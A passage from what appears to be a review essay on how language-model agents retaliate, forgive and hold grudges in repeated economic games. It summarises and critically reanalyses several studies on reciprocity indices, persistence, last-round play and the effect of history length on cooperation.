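Instructions may also explain some of the behaviour. In a related game, agents bid for a resource and received shares in proportion to their bids. The published prompt for that game told the agent to match low bids and to punish exploitation with a high bid in the next round. In one example, the agent had bid 0.1 and its partner 0.2. The agent stayed at 0.1, writing that it already earned more than before and that its partner had not yet seen its low bid. This response was lenient, but the prompt had encouraged the agent to signal cooperation in that way. The paper does not specify which prompt the agent received in the betrayal test.

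Unlike GPT-4, these agents responded to the approaching end of the game. In round nine, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 while the other stayed at 3.75. In round ten, an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5. The agents might therefore have responded differently to a betrayal in round nine than to the one in round six.

The partner in this test made amends only by producing less. A newer design, in *From Apology to Action* (2026), separates a verbal apology from one that includes a sacrifice. The experimenters fix the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent may learn that it defected against a cooperator without having chosen to. The agent then decides whether to apologise. In one experiment, an agent that apologises can also accept a larger penalty to reduce its opponent's. This could show whether a victim responds to the words or to the sacrifice, which a demand game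 without messages cannot do.

### What the model takes its partner to be

Whether a model should forgive depends on what it believes about its partner. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tried to measure that belief directly. Their test model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is a fairly small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted partners. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70 per cent chance that the game would continue.

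The researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model, in two multiple-choice questions, which of the five types of partner it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. The model's estimate of its partner's type tended to change before its choice of move did, which suggests that the reasoning contributed to the decision.

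The next table shows the average probability of the best move before and after the model reasons. It leaves out grim trigger because the best move against that partner depends on whether the model has already defected.

| Partner | Best move | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | Defect | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Chooses at random | Defect | 0.32 | 0.87 |
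| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning shifted the model from leaning towards cooperation to leaning towards defection with all four partners. This improved its play where defection was the best reply but harmed it against tit-for-tat, the only partner in the table that rewards forgiveness.

In games against the partner that always cooperated, the model exploited it without provocation. In one game, both players cooperated for seven rounds, then the model defected in all of the remaining 23. In another, the model concluded in its reasoning at round 14 that the partner had cooperated whatever the model did, and within a few sentences the probability of defection rose sharply. If this partner had defected once at the start, an observer might have mistaken the same behaviour for a grudge.

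Against tit-for-tat, the model often mistook a partner that was copying its defections for one that always defected. The error is easy to make after many rounds of mutual defection, which look the same whether the partner is copying the model or ignoring it. But in 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had identified the partner correctly earlier in its reasoning. Its average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten.

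The model could have tested its belief by cooperating once, since a tit-for-tat partner would have cooperated in the next round and a partner that always defects would not. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, continued mutual defection yields an expected 3.3 points or so. Returning to cooperation yields 7 points if the partner plays tit-for-tat, and about 2.3 if the partner always defects and the model gives up after one attempt. Trying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above roughly 21 per cent.

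The model's average estimate of that chance was still 43 per cent in the last ten rounds. The model was fairly sure of tit-for-tat in some games and had almost ruled it out in others, so the average does not show that the model should have made the attempt in every game. But it suggests that in many games the model could have profited from forgiving a partner it was unsure about.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also translated the model's internal activity into the words it made more likely at each point. In one round against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in the translation 605 tokens before the model wrote anything similar. Words about punishment appeared in the translation most often in games against the random partner, which never punishes, and only slightly less often against tit-for-tat and grim trigger. These words may therefore reflect how unpredictable a partner seems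 more than whether it is retaliating.

These results come from one model of moderate size, and the researchers did not test whether correcting its belief would improve its play. The same confusion could arise in a repeated demand game after both players have asked for 60 several times. But testing the partner would be less risky there, because a model that drops from 60 to 50 loses nothing if the partner repeats 60.

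## Estimates of how far models condition on the partner's last move

Scripted partners show how a model responds to a few chosen events. Researchers can use records of many rounds to estimate how strongly a model's moves depend on its partner's previous moves more generally. They calculate how often the model cooperated after its partner cooperated and how often it cooperated after its partner defected. The first rate minus the second, called the reciprocity index, is 100 percentage points for a tit-for-tat player and should be about zero for a player that ignores its partner.

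### Rates for 25 models

Affonso calculated both rates for every model in his experiment, combining all partners and the ten games he classes as cooperation games. The table shows the rates for six of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Index | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 | Strict reciprocator |
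| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 74.7 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 | Anti-reciprocator |

A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and less than 10 per cent after a defection. A grudge-holder cooperates less than 3 per cent of the time after a defection. An unconditional defector rarely cooperates after either move, and an anti-reciprocator cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso's supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators for the eight models in between.

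Twenty-four of the 25 models have a positive index. GPT-5 Nano's is close to zero, partly because it cooperated in only 1.5 per cent of rounds and so could hardly cooperate less after its partner defected.

Llama 3.3 70B is the exception, cooperating more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. Its rates come from more than 3,000 rounds, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Affonso considers whether the model learned contrarian reasoning or whether its training had an odd side effect, but his data are not enough to tell. Combining different games could also produce the gap. If Llama cooperated more in the games where its partners defected more, the combined rates would show this pattern even if it ignored its partner's moves within each game.

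### What would show a grudge

A low rate of cooperation straight after a defection is consistent with both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. If a partner defects only in round three of a ten-round game, both strategies defect in round four.

| Rounds in which the player cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the defection (round 4) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Before the defection could matter (rounds 2 and 3) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
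| After the partner has returned (rounds 5 to 10) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Tit-for-tat and grim-trigger players behave differently only after a partner who defected has returned to cooperation. Affonso's rate of cooperation after the partner cooperates combines these rounds with rounds in which the partner had never defected. Gemini 3 Flash's 83.6 per cent therefore fits either a tit-for-tat player that sometimes defects unprovoked or a grim-trigger player whose partners seldom returned to cooperation after defecting.

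Affonso also applies the labels inconsistently. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of its partners' defections, which makes it a grudge-holder by his definition, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator.

The classification of the most capable models depends on a few moves. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5 per cent of 179 defections (about eight moves) and Gemini 3 Pro after 2.8 per cent of 181 (about five). One more cooperative move would have put Gemini 3 Pro above the 3 per cent threshold. The 95 per cent intervals run from about 2.3 to 8.6 per cent for Opus 4.6 and from 1.2 to 6.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and even these are too narrow because rounds from the same game are not independent. Gemini 3 Flash's rate is much more precise, at 0.3 per cent of 1,875 defections. That model almost never forgives before its partner returns to cooperation, but the rate does not show whether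 it forgives afterwards.

Affonso argues that the Anthropic models avoid permanent mutual defection after a single offence because they forgive 4 to 9 per cent of defections. These rates would not help much in a ten-round game, since a player that forgives 4.5 per cent of defections and faces nine in a row has only about a one-in-three chance of cooperating even once.

The choice of partners also affects the rate. One of the 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma always defects. Opus 4.6 played only against scripts. If it met that script once in each of the four versions of the game, as the design intended, those games supplied 36 of its 179 defections. A sensible player soon stops cooperating with such a partner, even if it forgives other partners.

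A model's measured forgiveness rate depends on its partners as well as its rule. For example, a model that forgives only a partner's first defection will forgive one defection out of one when the partner defects once, and one out of nine when the partner always defects. With one partner of each kind, the combined rate is 20 per cent, and it falls towards 11 per cent as the share of always-defecting partners grows.

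### How persistence can look like a grudge

A model can have a high index without responding to its partner at all. Suppose a model plays 20 ten-round games against a tit-for-tat script. It cooperates in every round of ten games and defects in every round of the other ten, for reasons unrelated to its partner.

| Model's play | Games | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
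|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | 10 | 90 of 90 | No such rounds |
| Defects in every round | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 80 |
| All games together | 20 | 90 of 100 | 0 of 80 |

This model's rates of 90 and 0 per cent make it a grudge-holder by Affonso's definition and are close to those of Gemini 3 Flash. But the partner does all the reciprocating, since it defects only because the model did. Several of Affonso's scripts and many of the models in cross-play also respond to the tested model's moves, so his rates probably include some of this effect.

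Persistence cannot fully explain Opus 4.6's behaviour. The model cooperated in the first round of every game, then defected in the second round of 29 per cent of them. If it had only repeated its own last move, it would have kept cooperating. Persistence could still prolong a punishment, because a model that retaliates once and then repeats itself keeps defecting after its partner has gone back to cooperating, as a grim-trigger player would.

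*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* separates the two tendencies by taking both players' last moves into account. Let p(CD) be the chance that a model cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and define p(CC), p(DC) and p(DD) in the same way, with the model's own move first. Then:

- reciprocity = ½ × [p(CC) − p(CD) + p(DC) − p(DD)]
- persistence = ½ × [p(CC) − p(DC) + p(CD) − p(DD)]

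Reciprocity measures how much a model's next move depends on its partner's last move, and persistence measures how much it depends on the model's own last move, each with all else equal. A tit-for-tat player has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. A player that always repeats its own last move has a reciprocity of 0 and a persistence of 1.

The researchers had five models play 2,000 ten-round games each, always against a copy of themselves. They presented the prisoner's dilemma as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise, told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish, and varied the language of the prompt and the size of the penalties. The table gives the results in percentage points.

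| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Persistence minus reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.1 | 27.7 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 57.3 | 40.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | 74.9 | 84.4 |

Persistence was larger in all five models, though only narrowly in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the interval for the difference almost reaches zero. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen, which was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

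The last column equals p(CD) − p(DC), which is how often a model cooperates after its partner defected against it, minus how often it cooperates after it defected against a cooperating partner. A tit-for-tat player would score −100. Qwen's score of 84.4 means that it cooperated at least 84 per cent of the time in the first situation and at most 16 per cent of the time in the second. Qwen's tendency to repeat its own last move explains both results, although the first alone would look like extreme forgiveness and the second alone like a grudge.

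Some of this persistence may reflect a disposition that is fixed within each game but differs between games. Qwen cooperated far more when the prompt called it selfish than when the prompt called it cooperative, and both Qwen and Grok often made the same move in all ten rounds. A model that always cooperates under one instruction and always defects under the other has a persistence of 100 points when the games are combined, even if its previous move has no influence on its next one. Calculating the contrasts separately for each instruction would help show how much of the persistence comes from such differences between games.

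Claude Haiku 4.5, which appears in both experiments, has an index of 63.4 points in Affonso's data and a reciprocity of 24.3 points here. One likely reason for the gap is that Affonso's index does not control for the model's own last move, though the games, partners and instructions also differed.

In a Nash demand game, a model's strong tendency to repeat its own demand could matter as much as its response to the partner. A model that opened at 50 would stay there and block a greedy partner without retaliating, while a model that had once dropped to 40 might keep accepting the smaller share. Nobody has yet estimated persistence and response to the partner separately in that game.

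### Asking for each response directly

Models seldom reach some situations in ordinary play, so another method is to describe each situation and ask for the next move. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked five models for an opening move in the prisoner's dilemma and for a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, labelled the options L and R, and told the models to answer with a single letter and no explanation. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated, in per cent.

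| Model | After it cooperated and the partner defected | After it defected and the partner cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 98 | 56 |

All four models cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o always defected when the partner had just defected against them. If the partner went back to cooperating while the model was punishing it, Claude Sonnet 4 resumed cooperation in every answer and GPT-4o in none.

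GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's are closer to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. A player following this strategy keeps defecting against a partner that has returned to cooperation, because defection earns it 5 points, but it cooperates again after both have defected. It is therefore exploiting its partner, whereas a grim-trigger player keeps defecting after mutual defection too. Akata and colleagues could not distinguish the two strategies because their partner defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-5, the fifth model, cooperated in 27 of 50 answers after defecting against a cooperator.

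Claude Sonnet 4's strategy, called Forgiver, punishes a defection for one round and then cooperates whatever the partner does. A partner that always defects therefore alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, an average of 3, which is the same as it would earn by cooperating. Because the 5 comes first, any chance that the game will end makes constant defection slightly more profitable than cooperation. Pal and colleagues accordingly found that Forgiver was a Nash equilibrium in an endless game but not in one with a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round. Against a partner that always defects, Claude Sonnet 4 would alternate between 0 points and 1, half of what it could earn by always defecting itself.

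Forgiver still did well against the other models' strategies. Pal and colleagues calculated the results of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, with each tournament drawing on a different version of the experiment, and Claude's strategy won 12. Most of its opponents were willing to cooperate, so these tournaments hardly tested it against a persistent defector.

The models' answers changed when the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one. Claude Sonnet 4 now defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had defected in the round before that. GPT-4o cooperated in the same situation, which a strict grim-trigger player would not do. GPT-5 became more likely to cooperate after its partner defected if it had itself defected one round earlier, as though the two defections cancelled out.

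Small additions to the prompt also changed whether models forgave. Llama 3.3 70B played a generous version of tit-for-tat in the original experiment, but switched to grim trigger when the prompt gave even a 1 per cent chance that the game would end. Adding "Play like a pro" had the same effect. When Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o almost always defected. "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally, and Llama adopted the Forgiver strategy.

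Two methods also gave very different results for Llama 3.3 70B. In Affonso's games, it cooperated in 19.9 per cent of rounds, and more often after defections than after cooperation. In the answers that Pal and colleagues collected, it always opened with cooperation, always cooperated again after mutual cooperation, and punished most defections. Affonso used a higher temperature than Pal and colleagues and showed the model the full record of play. According to his supplement, the letter that stood for cooperation could also change between rounds, which would make the record hard for a weaker model to read.

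Asking models how they would respond to described situations also has a weakness, since a model might behave differently in a game it is actually playing. Pal and colleagues had the models play ten-round games against each other and against copies of themselves, but no model defected before the last round, so these games contain no retaliation or forgiveness to compare with the models' answers.

### Tournaments with changing populations

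The evolutionary tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran in 2025 provide estimates from matches with many defections. A tournament usually began with two copies each of ten rule-based strategies and two language models. All 24 agents played each other, strategies with above-average scores tended to gain copies, and this repeated for five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros then calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

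In the tournaments, Google's models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperators, while OpenAI's models forgave more. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in one tournament, was the most likely to cooperate again, both after its partner defected against it and after it defected itself. The next table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4o mini at three different probabilities that the match ends after each round.

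| Chance of ending | Gemini cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini agents, start to end | GPT-4o mini agents, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |

Gemini's change of behaviour fits the theory, since even grim trigger needs at least a 50 per cent chance of another round to sustain cooperation. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when that chance was only 25 per cent, and died out.

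The 75 per cent tournament, however, provides little evidence about retaliation. Matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all decisions were opening moves, made before the partner had done anything. The gap between 2.2 and 95.7 per cent therefore mainly reflects how the models opened.

Models can also cooperate at similar rates but respond differently to a partner's last move. In the tournament with three language models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 95.8 per cent of rounds and GPT-4o mini in 95.7 per cent. Both began with four agents, but Claude finished with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Part of the difference in final numbers may be luck, since Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with only 20 or 24 agents. The models cooperated so often that many of the defections they faced probably came from an agent that moved at random, and forgiving that agent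 brings no benefit.

GPT-4o mini played forgivingly here, while GPT-4o's answers to the direct questions followed a grim trigger. The models themselves may explain the difference, but so may the prompts, since Payne and Alloui-Cros showed a longer record and asked for reasoning first.

### Cooperation in a known last round

The models in Affonso's ten-round games knew which round was the last. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent.

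| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 of its games, while Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, since its reasoning refers to fairness even at the end, but he also says that it may not apply backward induction.

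Opus 4.6's rate hardly changed between rounds nine and ten, so the model seems to have treated the last round like any other and kept responding to its partner's previous move. If so, it also kept retaliating when this could no longer influence its partner. Its punishments would then be more a habit of answering defection with defection than a calculated threat. Punishing did not lower its own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

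Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation depended on having more rounds to play. The threat of punishment may therefore have kept it cooperative through round nine, but is unlikely to work in round ten. Its last-round defections also lower the rate at which it cooperated after its partner had. If its partners cooperated as often in round nine as on average, leaving out the last round would raise that rate from 77.5 to about 87 per cent, much closer to Opus 4.6's.

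The two patterns suggest different behaviour at the end of a division game, where a model does lose points by punishing its partner. In the last round, a model that responds to the loss of future rounds as Gemini 3 Pro does might accept 40 points, while one that retaliates out of habit might refuse them. If it did refuse, its partner would have more reason to take its threats seriously near the end of the game.

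Models from the same developer can differ in whether they defect in the last round. Pal and colleagues ran ten-round games with a known end, in which only GPT-5 defected in the last round and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated throughout.

### Changes between model generations

Successive versions of a model can respond very differently to a partner. The table shows two product lines from Affonso's data, and all six models faced the same set of partners.

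| Model | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 |

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, while Google's became more cooperative. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini but had a higher index because it forgave far fewer defections. Of the three Google models, Gemini 3 Flash was the most cooperative and the least likely to forgive a defection immediately.

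Among OpenAI's larger models, cooperation fell from 53.7 per cent of rounds for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 per cent for GPT-5.3, then partly recovered to 48.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. The index for Anthropic's Opus models barely changed, from 86.3 points for version 4.5 to 88.3 for version 4.6. But Sonnet's last-round cooperation rose from 32.2 to 58.9 per cent between the same versions, so play at the end of a game can change even when the index is stable.

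By Affonso's figures, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would raise an agent's defection rate from about 50 to 94 per cent of rounds. He warns that the new agent would defect 33 times more often, but that factor is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model. Even with the smaller change, the agent would almost stop rewarding a fair partner, and a partner that relied on the earlier model's behaviour would lose points until it noticed the change.

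## Experiments that vary how much history the agent sees

An agent can retaliate only for offences that its prompt still shows. A short record of past rounds might therefore make an agent forgive sooner, but it could also keep the agent from noticing that its partner is habitually greedy. Researchers can measure the effect by changing the length of the record and keeping the rest of the game the same.

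*The Memory Curse* tested seven open-weight models in four games at nine history lengths, from 0 to 80 rounds, and repeated each combination three times. All players in a game were copies of the same model. The history showed every player's past moves and the agent's own payoffs. The prompt asked the agents to reason briefly and maximise their long-run payoff, and gave a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one.

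With a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, fewer than one game in a hundred would reach the 500-round maximum. But the games seem to have run that long, because the paper reports about 378,000 reasoning traces, which is one per round for 756 games of 500 rounds.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. Another was the trust game, in which two cooperators earn 10 points each and two defectors earn 4, but one of the players can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator, who then gets nothing. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and the player with the lower claim gains at the other's expense.

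### Where cooperation fell

The table gives the cooperation rate, in per cent, for six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
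| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods game | 3.8 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Agents usually cooperated more when they saw a little history, but often cooperated less as they saw more of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 84.9 per cent of the time with three rounds of history, and its steepest fall in cooperation came between three rounds and five. An agent that sees the full record of a ten-round game sees up to nine past rounds, so the common ten-round experiments may already include some of this effect.

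According to the paper, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. It describes these declines as severe and steady, but it included any combination in which cooperation was below 95 per cent at any history length. Cooperation was lower with 80 rounds of history than with two in all 18, and it fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose rate in the trust game fell by only 3 points. The paper calls the remaining ten combinations immune, but one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, dropped to 90.2 per cent with ten rounds of history and so does not meet the paper's own 95 per cent threshold.

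Five of the seven models cooperated in at least 99.9 per cent of moves in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length from one round up. This is weak evidence that they forgive, because their partners almost never defected. The paper argues that the stronger models notice defection and cooperate anyway, because some of them mention defection in up to about 90 per cent of their reasoning. But when nobody has defected, those mentions can only be about defection that might happen.

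Three runs are also too few for precise estimates. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate averaged 34.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 46.6. One run of almost complete cooperation and two of almost none would produce these figures. When it saw only ten rounds of history, the same model cooperated in every round of all three runs. The decline across many models and games is therefore more reliable than any single cooperation rate.

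### How one hostile move could spread

In the researchers' explanation, an agent occasionally makes a hostile move, possibly just because of the randomness in how a model picks its words, and its partner responds by defecting. Both moves stay in the record until they are older than the history length, and while they are visible they give each agent a reason to defect again. The new defections also enter the record, until it consists mostly of defections and the model continues that pattern.

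Suppose an agent defects whenever its record contains a defection by its partner. With one round of history, this is tit-for-tat. With two or more, a pair of such agents never recovers from a single defection, because each keeps adding new defections to the other's record. To recover, one of them must first cooperate despite its partner's recorded defections. After that, a two-round record is free of defections once both agents have cooperated for two rounds in a row, while an 80-round record takes 80 rounds.

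With short histories, agents sometimes forgave a partner before it had returned to cooperation. In the trust game, a Gemma agent that saw two rounds of history switched to cooperation in round three, although its partner had just defected, and wrote that this might break the pattern. With 80 rounds of history, a Gemma agent in round 256 saw that its partner kept defecting and decided to keep defecting too.

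A GPT-OSS-20B agent with 20 rounds of history took a position between these two. In the public goods game, it was willing to forgive the other two players, but it resolved to contribute only after both had done so. If all three copies follow this rule, none of them will contribute first.

These examples illustrate the explanation but don't prove it. An agent in round three sees the same two rounds whether its record can hold two or 80, so Gemma's two decisions may differ because of the stage of the game, the length of the record, or both. The paper also reports overall cooperation rates, but not how often agents cooperated after a partner defected. The overall rates would look much the same whether longer records made agents retaliate more often or made them slower to resume cooperation afterwards.

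### Replacing old rounds with friendly ones

A longer record also makes the prompt longer, and models may handle long prompts badly. To test this, the researchers kept the trust game record at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates with those for ordinary records of 80 rounds and two rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds | 2 real rounds only |
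|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

All five models cooperated more when the record was just as long but friendlier, so length alone cannot explain the decline. With the friendlier record, they also cooperated more than they did with only two real rounds. A long history therefore seems to support cooperation if it shows good behaviour and undermine it if it shows defection.

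Recent rounds evidently influenced the models more than old ones. When 40 of the 80 rounds were invented, at least half of the moves in the record were cooperative, yet the models cooperated only 11 to 32 per cent of the time, so they were not just copying the most common move.

The invented rounds replaced both the agent's own past moves and its partner's. An agent might have cooperated because its partner looked trustworthy, which would be reciprocity, or because its own past moves were all shown as cooperative, which would be persistence. Replacing only one player's moves at a time would distinguish these explanations.

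A second version of the test, in the traveler's dilemma, used invented rounds that mixed extremely high and extremely low claims in the same proportions as the original play. With only two real rounds left in the record, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time when all the invented rounds were friendly and 3.1 per cent with this mixture. Mistral-7B's rates were 52.4 and 28.8 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated almost every time in both versions, and the paper treats them as immune. But these two models hardly ever made low claims in ordinary play. If the mixture reflected each model's own play, their invented rounds contained almost no low claims, and their cooperation would be weak evidence of immunity.

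### Pairing short and long memories

When two copies of a model stop cooperating, it is impossible to tell from the record which of them caused the breakdown. The researchers therefore gave one player in the trust game two rounds of history and the other 80. In all five models, the agent with the longer history cooperated less. For Gemma, the cooperation rate was 17.7 per cent for the long-memory agent and 38.0 per cent for its partner. Since the long-memory agent faced the more cooperative partner, its lower rate was not just a response to worse treatment.

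Part of the gap could come from the players' roles rather than their memory lengths. Payoffs in this trust game depend on role, and the short-memory agent was always player one. The paper does not give separate rates for the two roles when both players have the same history length. Swapping the memory lengths between the roles would show whether role contributed to the gap.

The public goods game doesn't have this problem, because all three players face the same payoffs. When one agent saw two rounds of history and the other two saw 80, the agent with the short history cooperated much more often in two of the five models. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 37.7 per cent of the time with the short history and 5.0 per cent with the long one, while Mistral-7B cooperated 70.6 per cent of the time with the short history and 48.8 per cent with the long one. The difference was about 5 points for Gemma and close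 to zero for the two Llama models.

The paper also concludes that a single long-memory agent spreads distrust through the group, but groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B agents cooperated more when one or two of them had a long memory. They cooperated 82.6 per cent of the time when every agent had a short memory, 88.7 per cent with one long-memory agent and 90.1 per cent with two. Groups with only long-memory agents, however, averaged 45.8 per cent.

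A scripted partner removes this interaction between agents. Fontana and colleagues used one in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and varied how much of the game's history the prompt contained. The length of the history did not change how often Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated, but Llama 2 cooperated more when it saw the full record. A longer record may harm cooperation most when both agents react to it, since each then gives the other new reasons for distrust.

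### Removing the written reasoning

The researchers next told the models to give only their move, without explaining it. At 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game without a chain of thought and in 6.9 per cent of rounds with one. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 85.2 per cent of the time without a chain of thought and 8.0 per cent with one. The researchers conclude that reasoning worsens the effect of long histories because the models use it to list past defections and justify retaliation.

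Those examples come from a list that gives, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. Over all 28 combinations at 80 rounds, models cooperated more without reasoning in 17, equally often in seven and less often in four. In one of those four, the public goods game, Gemma never contributed without reasoning and contributed 53.0 per cent of the time with it.

Removing the reasoning from the answer hardly changed the effect of a longer history for the two GPT-OSS models. When the history grew from two to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 71.5 points with or without that reasoning. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell by 85 points with it and 89 without. The decline therefore does not require a chain of thought in the answer. The two models may still have reasoned before giving their move, because they are trained to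 do so and the researchers changed only the instructions.

Some of the results without reasoning look wrong. Gemma's contribution rate in the public goods game was 0 per cent with two rounds of history, 79.2 per cent with three and 0 per cent again with five. With reasoning, its rate at three rounds was 71.0 per cent. Several other combinations also jump towards the figure with reasoning when the history is three rounds long, so the researchers may have mixed up some of the runs.

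Even where reasoning clearly reduced cooperation, it may not have made the models less forgiving. A model that reasons might notice the gain from defecting and defect first, setting off the usual spiral of retaliation. Without reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B never defected in the trust game at 80 rounds, so those games contain no defection for it to forgive. A better comparison would give a model the same record of a past defection twice, once with reasoning and once without.

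### Training a model to look ahead

The researchers also counted words in the agents' reasoning to see whether long histories made the agents more vindictive or less able to trust. As the history grew from two to 80 rounds, words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common, becoming slightly rarer in four of the five models analysed. Words about trust and mutual benefit declined in all five, by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. These counts fit poorly with the paper's introduction, which describes agents with long memories as more defensive.

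Agents that kept cooperating also used more forward-looking language. In the ten combinations that the paper calls immune, such language made up 50.4 per cent of the matching terms at 80 rounds, compared with 34.0 per cent in the rest. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the terms, because their forward-looking list includes "maintain cooperation" and "continue cooperating", which an agent is unlikely to write unless the players have been cooperating.

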